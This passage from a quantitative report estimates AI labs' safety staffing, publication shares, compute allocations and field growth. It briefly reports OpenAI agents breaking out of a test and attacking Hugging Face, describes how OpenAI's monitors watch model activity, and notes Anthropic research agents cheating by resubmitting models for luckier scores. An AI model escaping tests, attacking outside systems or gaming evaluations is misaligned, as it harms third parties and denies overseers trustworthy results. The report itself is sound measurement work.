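Later team changes caused the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI reassigned the seven members of its Mission Alignment team within the company. Counting by team name would record a loss of seven people, even if they all kept doing the same work. A newly listed team can also make existing work look like growth. OpenAI's July 2026 list of safety subteams includes "Preparedness", which was missing from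 its December list, but the company had already published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

An estimator can avoid most of these errors by following people instead of teams. The estimator records whether each person on the first list left, moved to other work, or stayed in safety under any team name, then adds new arrivals. This takes longer and requires knowing what people do after a move. Former colleagues are most useful for finding that out.

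Dissolving a safety team can do damage that a headcount doesn't measure. Its members may lose a leader who could argue for computing power or a delayed release, and a new manager may gradually move them to product work. It is best to record the reorganisation as a separate event, without assuming that the number of safety staff fell by the size of the team.

### Inferring the share from publications

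Since staff data are so poor, Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to infer the labs' priorities from what they publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke then used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else, rounded the safety probability to yes or no, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

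The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke thought people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by current output might rank them equally. But the 90% intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one could change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

The decline at Anthropic may not be real. A commenter on Finke's LessWrong version noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. Finke accepted that the analysis needed a second version. Suppose Anthropic published 20 posts in one year, 10 of them on safety, and 40 in a later year, 20 of them on safety, but put 10 of the later safety posts only on the alignment site. The safety share on the main blog would fall from 50% to 33% (10 out of 30),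 although the true share stayed at 50%. OpenAI opened its own alignment blog in December 2025, so anyone who repeats the study will have to search that too.

Finke thought the biggest flaw in his analysis was that the publications he counted weren't comparable across companies. A paper on Google DeepMind's index is much more routine than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. He suggested counting preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors.

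Better units would not account for unpublished work. Another commenter argued that the important number is the safety share of work on frontier language models, and that labs publish little of their work on these models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models, which makes its safety share look lower than those of the other two labs. Finke expected labs to publish successful capability research after about six months, but the commenter replied that they rarely share research that would improve frontier models.

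A simple formula shows how much this matters. If s is the safety share of research staff, and safety researchers publish r times as often as their colleagues, then

safety share of publications = s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

If 10% of a company's staff work on safety and publish as often as their colleagues, 10% of its publications are about safety. If they publish five times as often, the share is 36%. Nobody outside the labs knows the actual ratio of publication rates, and growing secrecy about capabilities could by itself explain some of the increase in the safety share of OpenAI's publications. Finke's shares are reasonable evidence of what the companies choose to publish, but not of how they divide their staff.

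### One company's share, four ways

For OpenAI, the low numerator is McAleese's 15 and the high one is the unverified 200. Intelligibberish reports that the company planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, nearly double its staff in March, so 4,500 is a reasonable guess for its March headcount. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its research staff, so the 1,000 in the table is an assumption.

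| Safety staff | Share of all staff (4,500) | Share of research staff (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 4.4% | 20% |

The highest result is 60 times the lowest, but neither is a good estimate. The 20% is too high because the 200 probably include moderators, security staff and others who are not among the 1,000 research staff. If half of them are researchers, the share is 10%. The 0.3% is too low if OpenAI's safety subteams have more than two people each. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects in July 2026. If each has six to twelve people, which is a guess, they have roughly 50 to 100 researchers in total, or 1% to 2% of all staff and 5% to 10% of research staff.

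The share of all staff is easier to calculate, and it shows how much of the whole company works on safety. It is a poor guide to research priorities because it falls whenever the company hires salespeople. According to Denain and Hutcheson, sales and related jobs grew from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open roles in a year.

Suppose OpenAI grows from 4,500 to 8,000 employees, 7% of the new hires are researchers, matching the share in its job adverts, and the number of safety researchers rises from 100 to 130. Safety researchers would fall from 2.2% to 1.6% of all staff, but rise from 10% to 10.4% of research staff.

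## Estimating the safety share of compute

A company can keep all its safety researchers and still cut their output by giving them fewer chips. Staff counts don't show this, so some outsiders ask what share of a company's compute goes to safety. The usual unit is the chip-hour, so ten chips running for 24 hours supply 240 chip-hours. Newer chips do more calculations per hour, so an estimator should first convert all chip-hours to hours on one model of chip.

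### Three denominators

The largest possible denominator is the compute a company has secured, meaning every chip it owns, rents or has ordered under contract, installed or not. A smaller one is the compute in operation, much of which goes to inference (running a trained model, for instance to answer customers). The smallest is research compute, which covers experiments, evaluations and the training of new models.

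Suppose a company has contracts for a million chips. It has 400,000 of them running, 300,000 for customers and 100,000 for research, and its safety researchers use 10,000.

| Denominator | Chips | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute secured by contract | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| All compute in operation | 400,000 | 2.5% |
| Research compute | 100,000 | 10% |

Research compute is the best denominator for judging a lab's research priorities because it doesn't change when the lab gains many new customers. Safety's share of secured compute can fall as soon as the company signs a large compute contract, even if the safety team's work stays the same.

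The safety share also depends on when total compute is measured. If a company promises 20% of the chips it has today and its total then grows tenfold, those chips make up 2% of the new total.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known figure for safety compute comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

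A source who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, these readings would give the following numbers of chips:

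| Reading | Years 1 to 3, each | Year 4 | Total in chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2% at first, the rest at the end | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

Under the first reading, OpenAI committed four times as much compute as under either of the others. Under the last, it could have spent very little compute on the problem until mid-2026 and still met its commitment.

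Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Leike had said publicly when he resigned that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", so the shortage itself is well supported.

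According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 found that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Older chips are slower, so the team's share of the calculations was smaller still. For example, if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 2% of the chips supply about 0.7% of the calculations.

Growth in OpenAI's total compute is unlikely to explain the gap. The total would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months before OpenAI disbanded the team to turn 20% into 2%, and Kahn's sources were comparing with the compute of July 2023 anyway. Still, a share of 1% to 2% in the first year doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the promise was too vague for anyone to check and the third reading allows that share.

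Tech Brew reports no reply from OpenAI to the New Yorker's figure, but the company had answered the general charge in 2024. In *Letter to OpenAI*, available from Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked whether the company would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it gave to safety research. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would uphold the 20% over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), so the question about the actual percentage no longer applied. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated this in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

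The original announcement partly supports them. In it, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute didn't all have to go to Superalignment. But OpenAI promised the 20% specifically for superintelligence alignment, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Altman's "safety efforts across the entire company" is a much broader numerator. His post also omitted the original phrase "secured to date", so it doesn't specify which compute the 20% is a share of.

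With these changes, both sides' numbers could be right. For example, OpenAI would reach its 20% if the Superalignment team used 2% of the compute and everything else the company calls safety, perhaps including preference tuning, used another 18%. Outsiders would need a breakdown by type of work to check this.

### The other 20%

The 20% figure appeared again in August 2026, as OpenAI's estimate of the compute needed for monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by monitoring far more of its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and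 review the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored".

| | Promise of 2023 | Monitoring cost of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on superintelligence alignment | Catching dangerous behaviour in running models |
| Denominator | All compute secured by July 2023 | Only the inference being monitored |
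| Period | Four years | As long as the monitored work goes on |
| Type of figure | Commitment | Estimate of a cost |

OpenAI monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more advanced Astra, it monitors all inference with tools. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute this work uses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so the 20% can't be converted into a share of the total. If monitored inference took up 10% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use the equivalent of 2% of the total, and if it took up 40%, monitoring would use 8%.

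Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, said that the monitoring overhead isn't 20% of all internal inference. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mistakenly described it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Every 100 units of monitored inference need 20 more for the monitors, so even a cluster that did nothing else would use only 20 of every 120 units, or about 17% of its compute, on monitoring.

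#### Research or running cost?

Most spending on monitoring looks like an operating cost. It rises with the amount of work being watched, so twice as many training runs would cost about twice as much to monitor without anyone learning anything new about alignment. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security as three separate safeguards. Altman made the same distinction when he told Heath, in a remark quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI had moved a good deal of computing power into alignment research, and more into the new monitoring. He gave no amount for either. The newsletter's author sees monitoring as a way to find out that alignment has failed, and thinks it can't replace alignment.

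There is a case for counting it as research, though. The monitored workloads are themselves largely research, and an OpenAI spokesperson described the cost as part of internal research, according to The Next Web. The alarms also give researchers real examples to study when they want to know why models deceive or evade controls, and a company that monitors everything will collect more of these examples than one that runs a few staged tests.

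The rule for staff and papers, that developing a monitor is research and running it is operations, also applies to compute. Compute for training a monitor, attacking it and measuring its false alarms would count as research, while compute for checking each day's runs would be listed separately. If researchers later study the alarms, the compute for that analysis is research, but the compute used to raise the alarms is still operations.

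#### Shares during a pause

Safety shares can also jump because other work has stopped. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its research systems on 20 July. From then until 6 August, more than half of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs that mainly tested safety and security improvements. That share would be a poor guide to OpenAI's priorities in a normal month.

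The company tightened the rules for Astra again on 7 August. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2% because researchers found other uses for most of the chips. A share based on one model would miss this shift, so the denominator should include all of a company's research compute.

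### AI agents as research labour

The Superalignment team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. A headcount would leave out that labour, and companies already have agents that do some of this work.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively.

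An agent's running time is at best a measure of effort, because an agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the other way round. It would therefore be misleading to add agents to the headcount and count a team of 100 alignment researchers with 3.1 agents each as 410 FTEs. Agents also still need supervision. In the six months before OpenAI published its figures, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

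The ratio is also an average over everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI gives no separate figure for alignment staff. If alignment staff use agents as much as their colleagues do, their share of research labour stays the same, because their labour and the total are both multiplied by 4.1. Agents change the share only if one group uses them more or benefits more from them.

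#### Two experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested agents on ten alignment faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, flattery of the user and obedience to jailbreaks (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

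The score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. These methods also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

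For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

This comparison favours the agents because they could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed on average 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with 20% for the six human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not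 as a direct contest.

An earlier experiment shows how much depends on the way agent work is converted into human work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the difference between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. The agents reached 97% after another 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. Those 800 hours could be worth any of the following amounts of human work:

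| Basis of the conversion | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|
| Running time, with 2,000 hours to a working year | 0.40 FTE |
| Cost, at the $150 an hour of the later study | 0.06 FTE |
| Improvement in the score, compared with the two researchers | 0.18 FTE |
| Improvement in a production model, Claude Sonnet 4 | None that was statistically significant |

The first three answers differ by a factor of almost seven. The last row is the most relevant to a company that wants safer products, but Anthropic tested only one of the agents' ideas at that scale and thinks the test may have been too limited.

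Both experiments used problems with a clear score, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it risky to use agents for such research. Many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The lab would then be confident in a model it had failed to align. Under those conditions, extra agent-hours could leave the lab worse off, and no rate for converting agent-hours into human hours would make sense.

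Agents can mislead even when their work is scored. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Somebody has to check for this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the earlier experiment, that there are still far more promising research directions than people to work on them. That is a good reason to keep counting people separately, however many agents they use.

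### People and compute side by side

An estimator can report human FTEs and compute in the same table without converting one into the other. Here is how it might look for an invented lab over one year, with compute in millions of chip-hours:

| | Alignment research | All research | Alignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (FTEs) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Compute for experiments and training | 20 | 800 | 2.5% |
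| Compute for research agents | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Alignment researchers at this lab make up 10% of the staff but use only 2.8% of the compute (25 million of 900 million chip-hours a year). Each of them has 250,000 chip-hours a year, about a quarter of what their colleagues have. Calculating this gap requires both the headcount and the compute share. If the lab spent a further 10 million chip-hours running monitors, counting those hours as alignment research would raise its share of compute to 3.8%.

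Agents and experiments need separate rows because an agent's inference replaces labour, whereas an experiment uses chips as equipment. For example, Anthropic's cost of $4 an hour in the August study covers only the agent's inference, while its cost of $22 an hour in the April study also includes training the models the agents experimented on.

Converting the compute into FTEs would also create false trends. If next year's agents do twice as much work on the same chips, an estimate that uses a fixed conversion rate will not reflect the improvement. If the price of agents halves and the lab spends the same amount, a count in dollars will not change even though the lab is running twice as many agents.

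A company could settle most of these questions by publishing:

- the chip-hours its safety work actually used, as well as any budget or promise
- separate amounts for alignment research, preference tuning, dangerous-capability evaluations, product safety and the running of monitors
- the total for research and the total for the whole company, over the same months
- the types of chip, or a conversion to one standard chip
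- the compute used by research agents, divided between alignment and other research
- the number of human FTEs in each category, and how it treated work that serves two purposes

Monthly or quarterly figures would be better than a yearly total, in which a pause like OpenAI's could be mistaken for a change of policy. A company that wants to keep its total compute secret could publish the percentages and let an auditor check them.

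### Spending as a cross-check on headcounts

Outside the companies, philanthropies and governments pay for much of the field, so their spending offers a rough test of whether a headcount is plausible:

FTEs supported = yearly spending on safety research ÷ yearly cost of one FTE

McAleese's 2025 list has 519 technical FTEs outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would cost $52 million a year at $100,000 each, the rate in the 80,000 Hours scoring table, or $130 million at $250,000 each, which might be closer once overheads and some compute are included. If all known grants and government budgets for technical safety came to $20 million, the headcount would probably be too high, unless universities were paying most of the salaries. If they came to $400 million, the list might be missing many people, or much of the money might be going to chips.

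Before making this comparison, an estimator has to convert announced funding into yearly spending. A grant of $15 million over three years adds $5 million a year. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund that passes it on to researchers, adding both organisations' published grants would count the money twice. Government budgets need the most care because one institute may pay for safety research, product testing and policy advice from the same budget.

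University funding adds error in the other direction. Universities often pay a professor's salary while a grant covers only students and equipment, so $50,000 of grant money may support more than half an FTE. With uncertainties of this size, the method can detect a headcount that is wrong by a factor of three or more, but it can't distinguish 500 people from 700.

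## Calculating growth and comparing it with AI research as a whole

Growth rates for the field range from 21% to more than 100% a year. Sources report growth over periods of anything from three to fifteen years, so an estimator first has to convert each figure to an annual rate:

annual growth = (end ÷ start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

For example, ETO's figure of 312% growth from 2018 to 2023 means that the number of articles grew by a factor of 4.12. The fifth root of 4.12 is about 1.33, so the number grew 33% a year and doubled every 2.4 years. Dividing 312% by five would give 62%, which is far too high because it ignores compounding.

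Another useful series comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute. It uses keywords to count "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, including the three in the conference tracker. This broad count covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security and safety.

| Series | Period | Change | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
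|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety organisations, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | – | 24% | 3.2 |
| Technical safety staff, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | – | 21% | 3.6 |
| Technical safety staff, published totals | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% | 3.0 |
| Technical safety staff, adjusted for changes in the list | 2022–2025 | 197 to 461 | 33% | 2.4 |
| All safety staff, published totals | 2022–2025 | 400 to 1,100 | 40% | 2.1 |
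| ETO's safety articles | 2018–2023 | 4.12-fold | 33% | 2.4 |
| Stanford HAI's responsible AI papers | 2019–2025 | 329 to 1,521 | 29% | 2.7 |
| Conference tracker's safety papers | 2019–2025 | 9 to 744 | 109% | 0.9 |
| All papers at the tracker's conferences | 2019–2025 | 2,701 to 12,249 | 29% | 2.8 |
| ETO's AI articles | 2017–2022 | 2.21-fold | 17% | 4.4 |

### Why the headcounts give different rates

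The 21% comes from the curve McAleese fitted to his backcast in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The backcast keeps every organisation at its 2025 size, so it captures growth only from new organisations. For 2022 it implies 386 technical FTEs, including 25 at organisations that have since closed, although McAleese counted only 277 at the time. Reaching the 2025 count of 604 takes annual growth of 16% from 386, or 30% from 277. Rounding the two counts to 300 and 600 reduces the second rate to 26%.

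The backcast rate is too low because existing organisations also hired people. Adjusting the two counts for the changes in McAleese's list gives 33%. The most plausible growth rate for technical staff between 2022 and 2025 is about 30% a year. Ryan Kidd's estimate of 25% is close to this, but he supplied some of the data for the 2025 count, so the two estimates aren't independent.

The 40% growth rate for all staff is less reliable. Non-technical staff rose from 86 to 489 FTEs between the two tables, or 78% a year, but much of that increase came from a longer list. The 2025 table has 25 non-technical organisations founded in 2022 or earlier, but the 2022 list had only 12, so at least 13 of the 25 were missing from it.

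McAleese also fitted a straight line to the non-technical totals and described it as growth of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. For example, a line from 86 in 2022 to 489 in 2025 would rise by 156% in the first year, 61% in the second and 38% in the third. An estimator who fits a line should report the number of people added per year instead of a percentage.

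### The forecast from 2022

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he later counted 604. He puts the error at about 20%, dividing the shortfall by the actual count. This makes the forecast look better than it was, because nearly half of the 604 were already there in 2022. Starting from 277, the model predicted an increase of 207 FTEs, while the count rose by 327. The model predicted only 63% of the increase, or growth of 20% a year instead of 30%.

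On the other hand, the 2025 count includes 143 FTEs at organisations missing from the first list, and the model could hardly predict that its author would find more organisations. Without those FTEs, the count is 461, slightly below the forecast. The 2022 count also included 80 people outside the listed organisations. If there were still 80 in 2025, the comparable total is 541. The forecast was therefore between 5% too high and 11% too low for the field as McAleese had defined it in 2022.

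That is a good result for a simple model, but it is only one test over three years. It also doesn't show whether growth was exponential, since linear growth could have produced nearly the same figure for 2025.

### Choosing the starting year

The conference tracker's growth of 109% a year starts from only nine papers. Starting later changes the result considerably:

| Starting year | Safety papers that year | Annual growth to 2025 | 95% range from chance alone |
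|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 109% | 87–133% |
| 2020 | 26 | 96% | 81–111% |
| 2021 | 31 | 121% | 102–142% |
| 2022 | 48 | 149% | 126–175% |
| 2023 | 101 | 171% | 145–201% |
| 2024 | 370 | 101% | 78–128% |

Annual growth rates are highest when measured from 2022 or 2023, even though the small base in 2019 might be expected to exaggerate growth. The main reason is that the number of papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, an increase of 266%. The number rose by only 19% in 2021, so the average of about 109% a year is correct but doesn't describe a typical year.

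The ranges treat the number of papers in each year as subject to random variation, like the number of accidents on a road. The standard error of the logarithm of the yearly growth factor is then roughly

√(1 ÷ start + 1 ÷ end) ÷ years

A larger starting number or a longer period reduces this error. Starting from 101 papers over two years gives about as much uncertainty as starting from nine over six years, so moving the start to a year with more papers doesn't necessarily make the annual rate more precise.

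Starting from a later year reduces the effect of classification errors, which the ranges don't account for. If the tracker's language model missed four safety papers in 2019 and none in 2025, annual growth over that period would be 96% instead of 109%. If it missed four in 2023 and none in 2025, annual growth from 2023 to 2025 would be 166% instead of 171%.

### General growth and safety's share

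Safety research can grow because AI research as a whole is growing, because safety's share is growing, or both. The number of safety papers equals the number of all papers times the safety share, so the growth factors multiply:

growth of safety papers = growth of all papers × growth of the share

At the tracker's conferences, accepted papers rose 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025 and the share about safety rose 18-fold, which together produced an 83-fold rise in safety papers. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor's contribution can be given as a percentage. Since ln 4.5 is about 1.5 and ln 83 is about 4.4, growth in accepted papers accounts for 34% of the total and the rising safety share for 66%. This split doesn't explain why the share rose.

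| Series | Safety research | All AI research | Safety share | Part due to general growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker, 2019–2025 | 83-fold | 4.5-fold | 18-fold | 34% |
| ETO, worldwide, 2017–2022 | 4.15-fold | 2.21-fold | 1.9-fold | 56% |
| ETO, American authors, 2019–2024 | 1.66-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.2-fold | 59% |
| ETO, Chinese authors, 2019–2024 | 4.65-fold | 2.19-fold | 2.1-fold | 51% |

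If safety articles and all AI articles each grew steadily at ETO's published rates, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole, and its yearly share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. Two successive editions of ETO's report put the share at about 2%, but each figure is a rounded average over six years, which can hide a large change within that period. The first edition's average was closer to 2.5%.

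The newest edition gives similar results. ETO's country figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles between 2019 and 2024, of which safety made up about 3%. Safety research also grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's tables. These comparisons are more reliable than growth rates taken from different editions, because changes to how ETO identifies authors' countries should affect both the safety figures and the overall figures.

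Safety's share of AI research can rise more slowly worldwide than within individual countries. Safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles but only 1.5% of Chinese and 1.2% of Indian ones. American AI research grew by 35% in five years, compared with 119% for China and 212% for India, so a growing part of the world's AI research comes from countries where safety's share is lower.

#### Definition, venue and period

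Stanford HAI's count helps explain why the tracker and ETO disagree so much about growth. It covers the same years as the tracker and includes the same three conferences, but uses a broader definition. Responsible AI papers grew by 29% a year, about as fast as the conferences themselves, and Stanford HAI reports that their share at the general conferences has stayed around 8% since 2019. The tracker's share rose 18-fold. Because the two counts cover the same years and nearly the same venues, the definition must account for most of the difference.

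If 8% of the papers at the tracker's conferences were on responsible AI, there would have been about 216 of them in 2019, while the tracker counted nine safety papers. Research on frontier systems and misalignment could therefore grow many times over without raising the broad share much, especially if researchers moved from older topics or described similar work in new terms. The share may also look flat partly because a list of keywords can miss newer alignment research.

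The choice of venue has less effect on the growth of broad counts. Stanford HAI's count grew by 32% a year between 2019 and 2023, nearly the same as ETO's 33% for 2018 to 2023. The venue does affect safety research's share of all papers, because the total number of papers grew much faster at the conferences than in AI research generally. If safety research grew by 30% a year, it would roughly keep its share at the conferences but gain share in ETO's database.

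The difference in periods explains part of the gap in growth rates but little of the difference in the split. From 2019 to 2022, the tracker's safety papers grew by 75% a year, still more than twice ETO's rate, and general growth accounted for 37% of the total.

#### A narrower comparison

"All AI research" includes a lot of work that has little to do with the systems alignment researchers worry about. ETO reports that research on large language models grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024, or 58% a year. Among the ten countries with the most safety articles, only India's safety research grew faster. Broad safety research therefore seems to have grown faster than AI research as a whole but more slowly than language-model research. The second comparison is less certain because language-model research also started from a small base, and the two categories overlap.

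The measured growth of AI research as a whole also depends on the database. Stanford HAI counts AI publications within computer science and finds a rise from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 9% a year. ETO's figure is 17% a year from 2017 to 2022. Estimators should take the safety and overall AI counts from the same database, because a safety growth rate of 33% looks more impressive next to 9% than next to 17%.

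### Compared with capability research staff

A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that the number of safety staff was growing more slowly than the number of capabilities researchers, which he estimated was growing by about 30–40% a year. He based this on OpenAI's growth from about 300 staff in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, the more than tripling of staff at Anthropic and DeepMind, and the rough doubling of the number of machine-learning papers every two years.

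The range is reasonable based on two of these trends. Tripling in four years is 32% a year, and doubling every two years is 41%. OpenAI's tenfold growth is much faster, at 78% a year. None of these trends directly tracks the number of capability researchers. Company headcounts include salespeople and safety staff, and the number of papers can grow because each researcher publishes more.

The commenter compared his range with the fitted growth rate of 21% a year, which covers the years since 2010 and is probably too low. A fairer comparison uses the rate for technical safety staff since 2022, which is 26% to 33% a year. If safety staff started at 10% of the combined workforce, their share after three years could be between 7.5% and 10.6%, depending on which ends of the two ranges are right. The evidence leans towards a falling share but doesn't establish one.

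More recent staff data are inconclusive. OpenAI's planned expansion in 2026 is poor evidence because research makes up a small part of its hiring. Stanford HAI's counts of AI authors and inventors for 2025 add up to about 520,000 people across 21 countries, excluding China. This total could serve as a very broad denominator for that year, but calculating a growth rate would require a comparable total for an earlier year.

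Alignment's share of research effort could fall even if its share of staff stayed constant. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Much of that capacity serves customers, but if research compute grew at a similar rate, the amount available per researcher rose quickly. A safety team that hired as fast as other teams but received the same number of chips each year would then have a shrinking share of research compute.

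### Checks before quoting a growth rate

The definition and the data collection should be the same at both ends of the period. A sudden change in one part of a series may mean that they weren't. In Stanford HAI's data, responsible AI papers with American authors fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while those with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications. It could be real, but American output halved in a year when the overall count rose by 19%, so anyone quoting these changes should first check that the records of authors' countries are equally complete in both years.

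The data for the first and last years also need to be complete. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses ETO's data, repeats the warning that recent years are incomplete. If 10% of the 2023 safety articles were missing, the true growth rate would be 36% a year rather than ETO's 33%. The tracker's 2026 figures are more obviously incomplete because they don't include NeurIPS. Ending the series in 2026 would reduce the calculated annual growth from 109% to 96% and make the field appear to have slowed down, even though the safety share rose from 6.1% to 8.3%.

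The published growth rate should come with the starting number and an error range. For headcounts, the range depends heavily on whether both counts contain the same errors. If the guesses in McAleese's first count erred independently, the true 2022 total was probably between 200 and 375 technical FTEs. Growth to 604 would then be between 17% and 45% a year, even if the later count was exactly right. But if he underestimated every organisation by the same proportion in both counts, the errors cancel and the growth rate is correct, although both totals are too low.

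Finally, a growth rate describes only the years used to calculate it. If the tracker's safety papers and the conferences both kept growing at their 2019–2025 rates, every accepted paper would be about safety by 2031. The headcount rates give more plausible projections, but these diverge quickly. Starting from 600 technical FTEs in 2025, growth of 21% a year gives about 1,600 in 2030, and growth of 33% gives about 2,500.

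## Separating the effect of competition from the growth of AI investment

Splitting the growth of safety research into general growth and a rising share doesn't explain why either happened. One common explanation is that frontier labs have more competitors than they did ten years ago, which may have pushed them to do more alignment research, or less. Another is that AI investment grew enormously over the same years, and some of that money would have reached alignment researchers however many companies there were.

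The effect of competition is the difference between the actual amount of alignment research and the amount there would have been with the same AI investment but fewer rival companies. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers have to infer it from cases where either rivalry or investment changed while the other stayed the same.

### Total output and safety share

Competition can raise the total amount of safety research while lowering its share of AI research. In this invented example, one company replaces several rivals:

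| | AI research spending | Safety share | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals | $100 billion | 3% | $3 billion |
| One company, same spending | $100 billion | 5% | $5 billion |
| One company, spending what it would choose without rivals | $40 billion | 5% | $2 billion |

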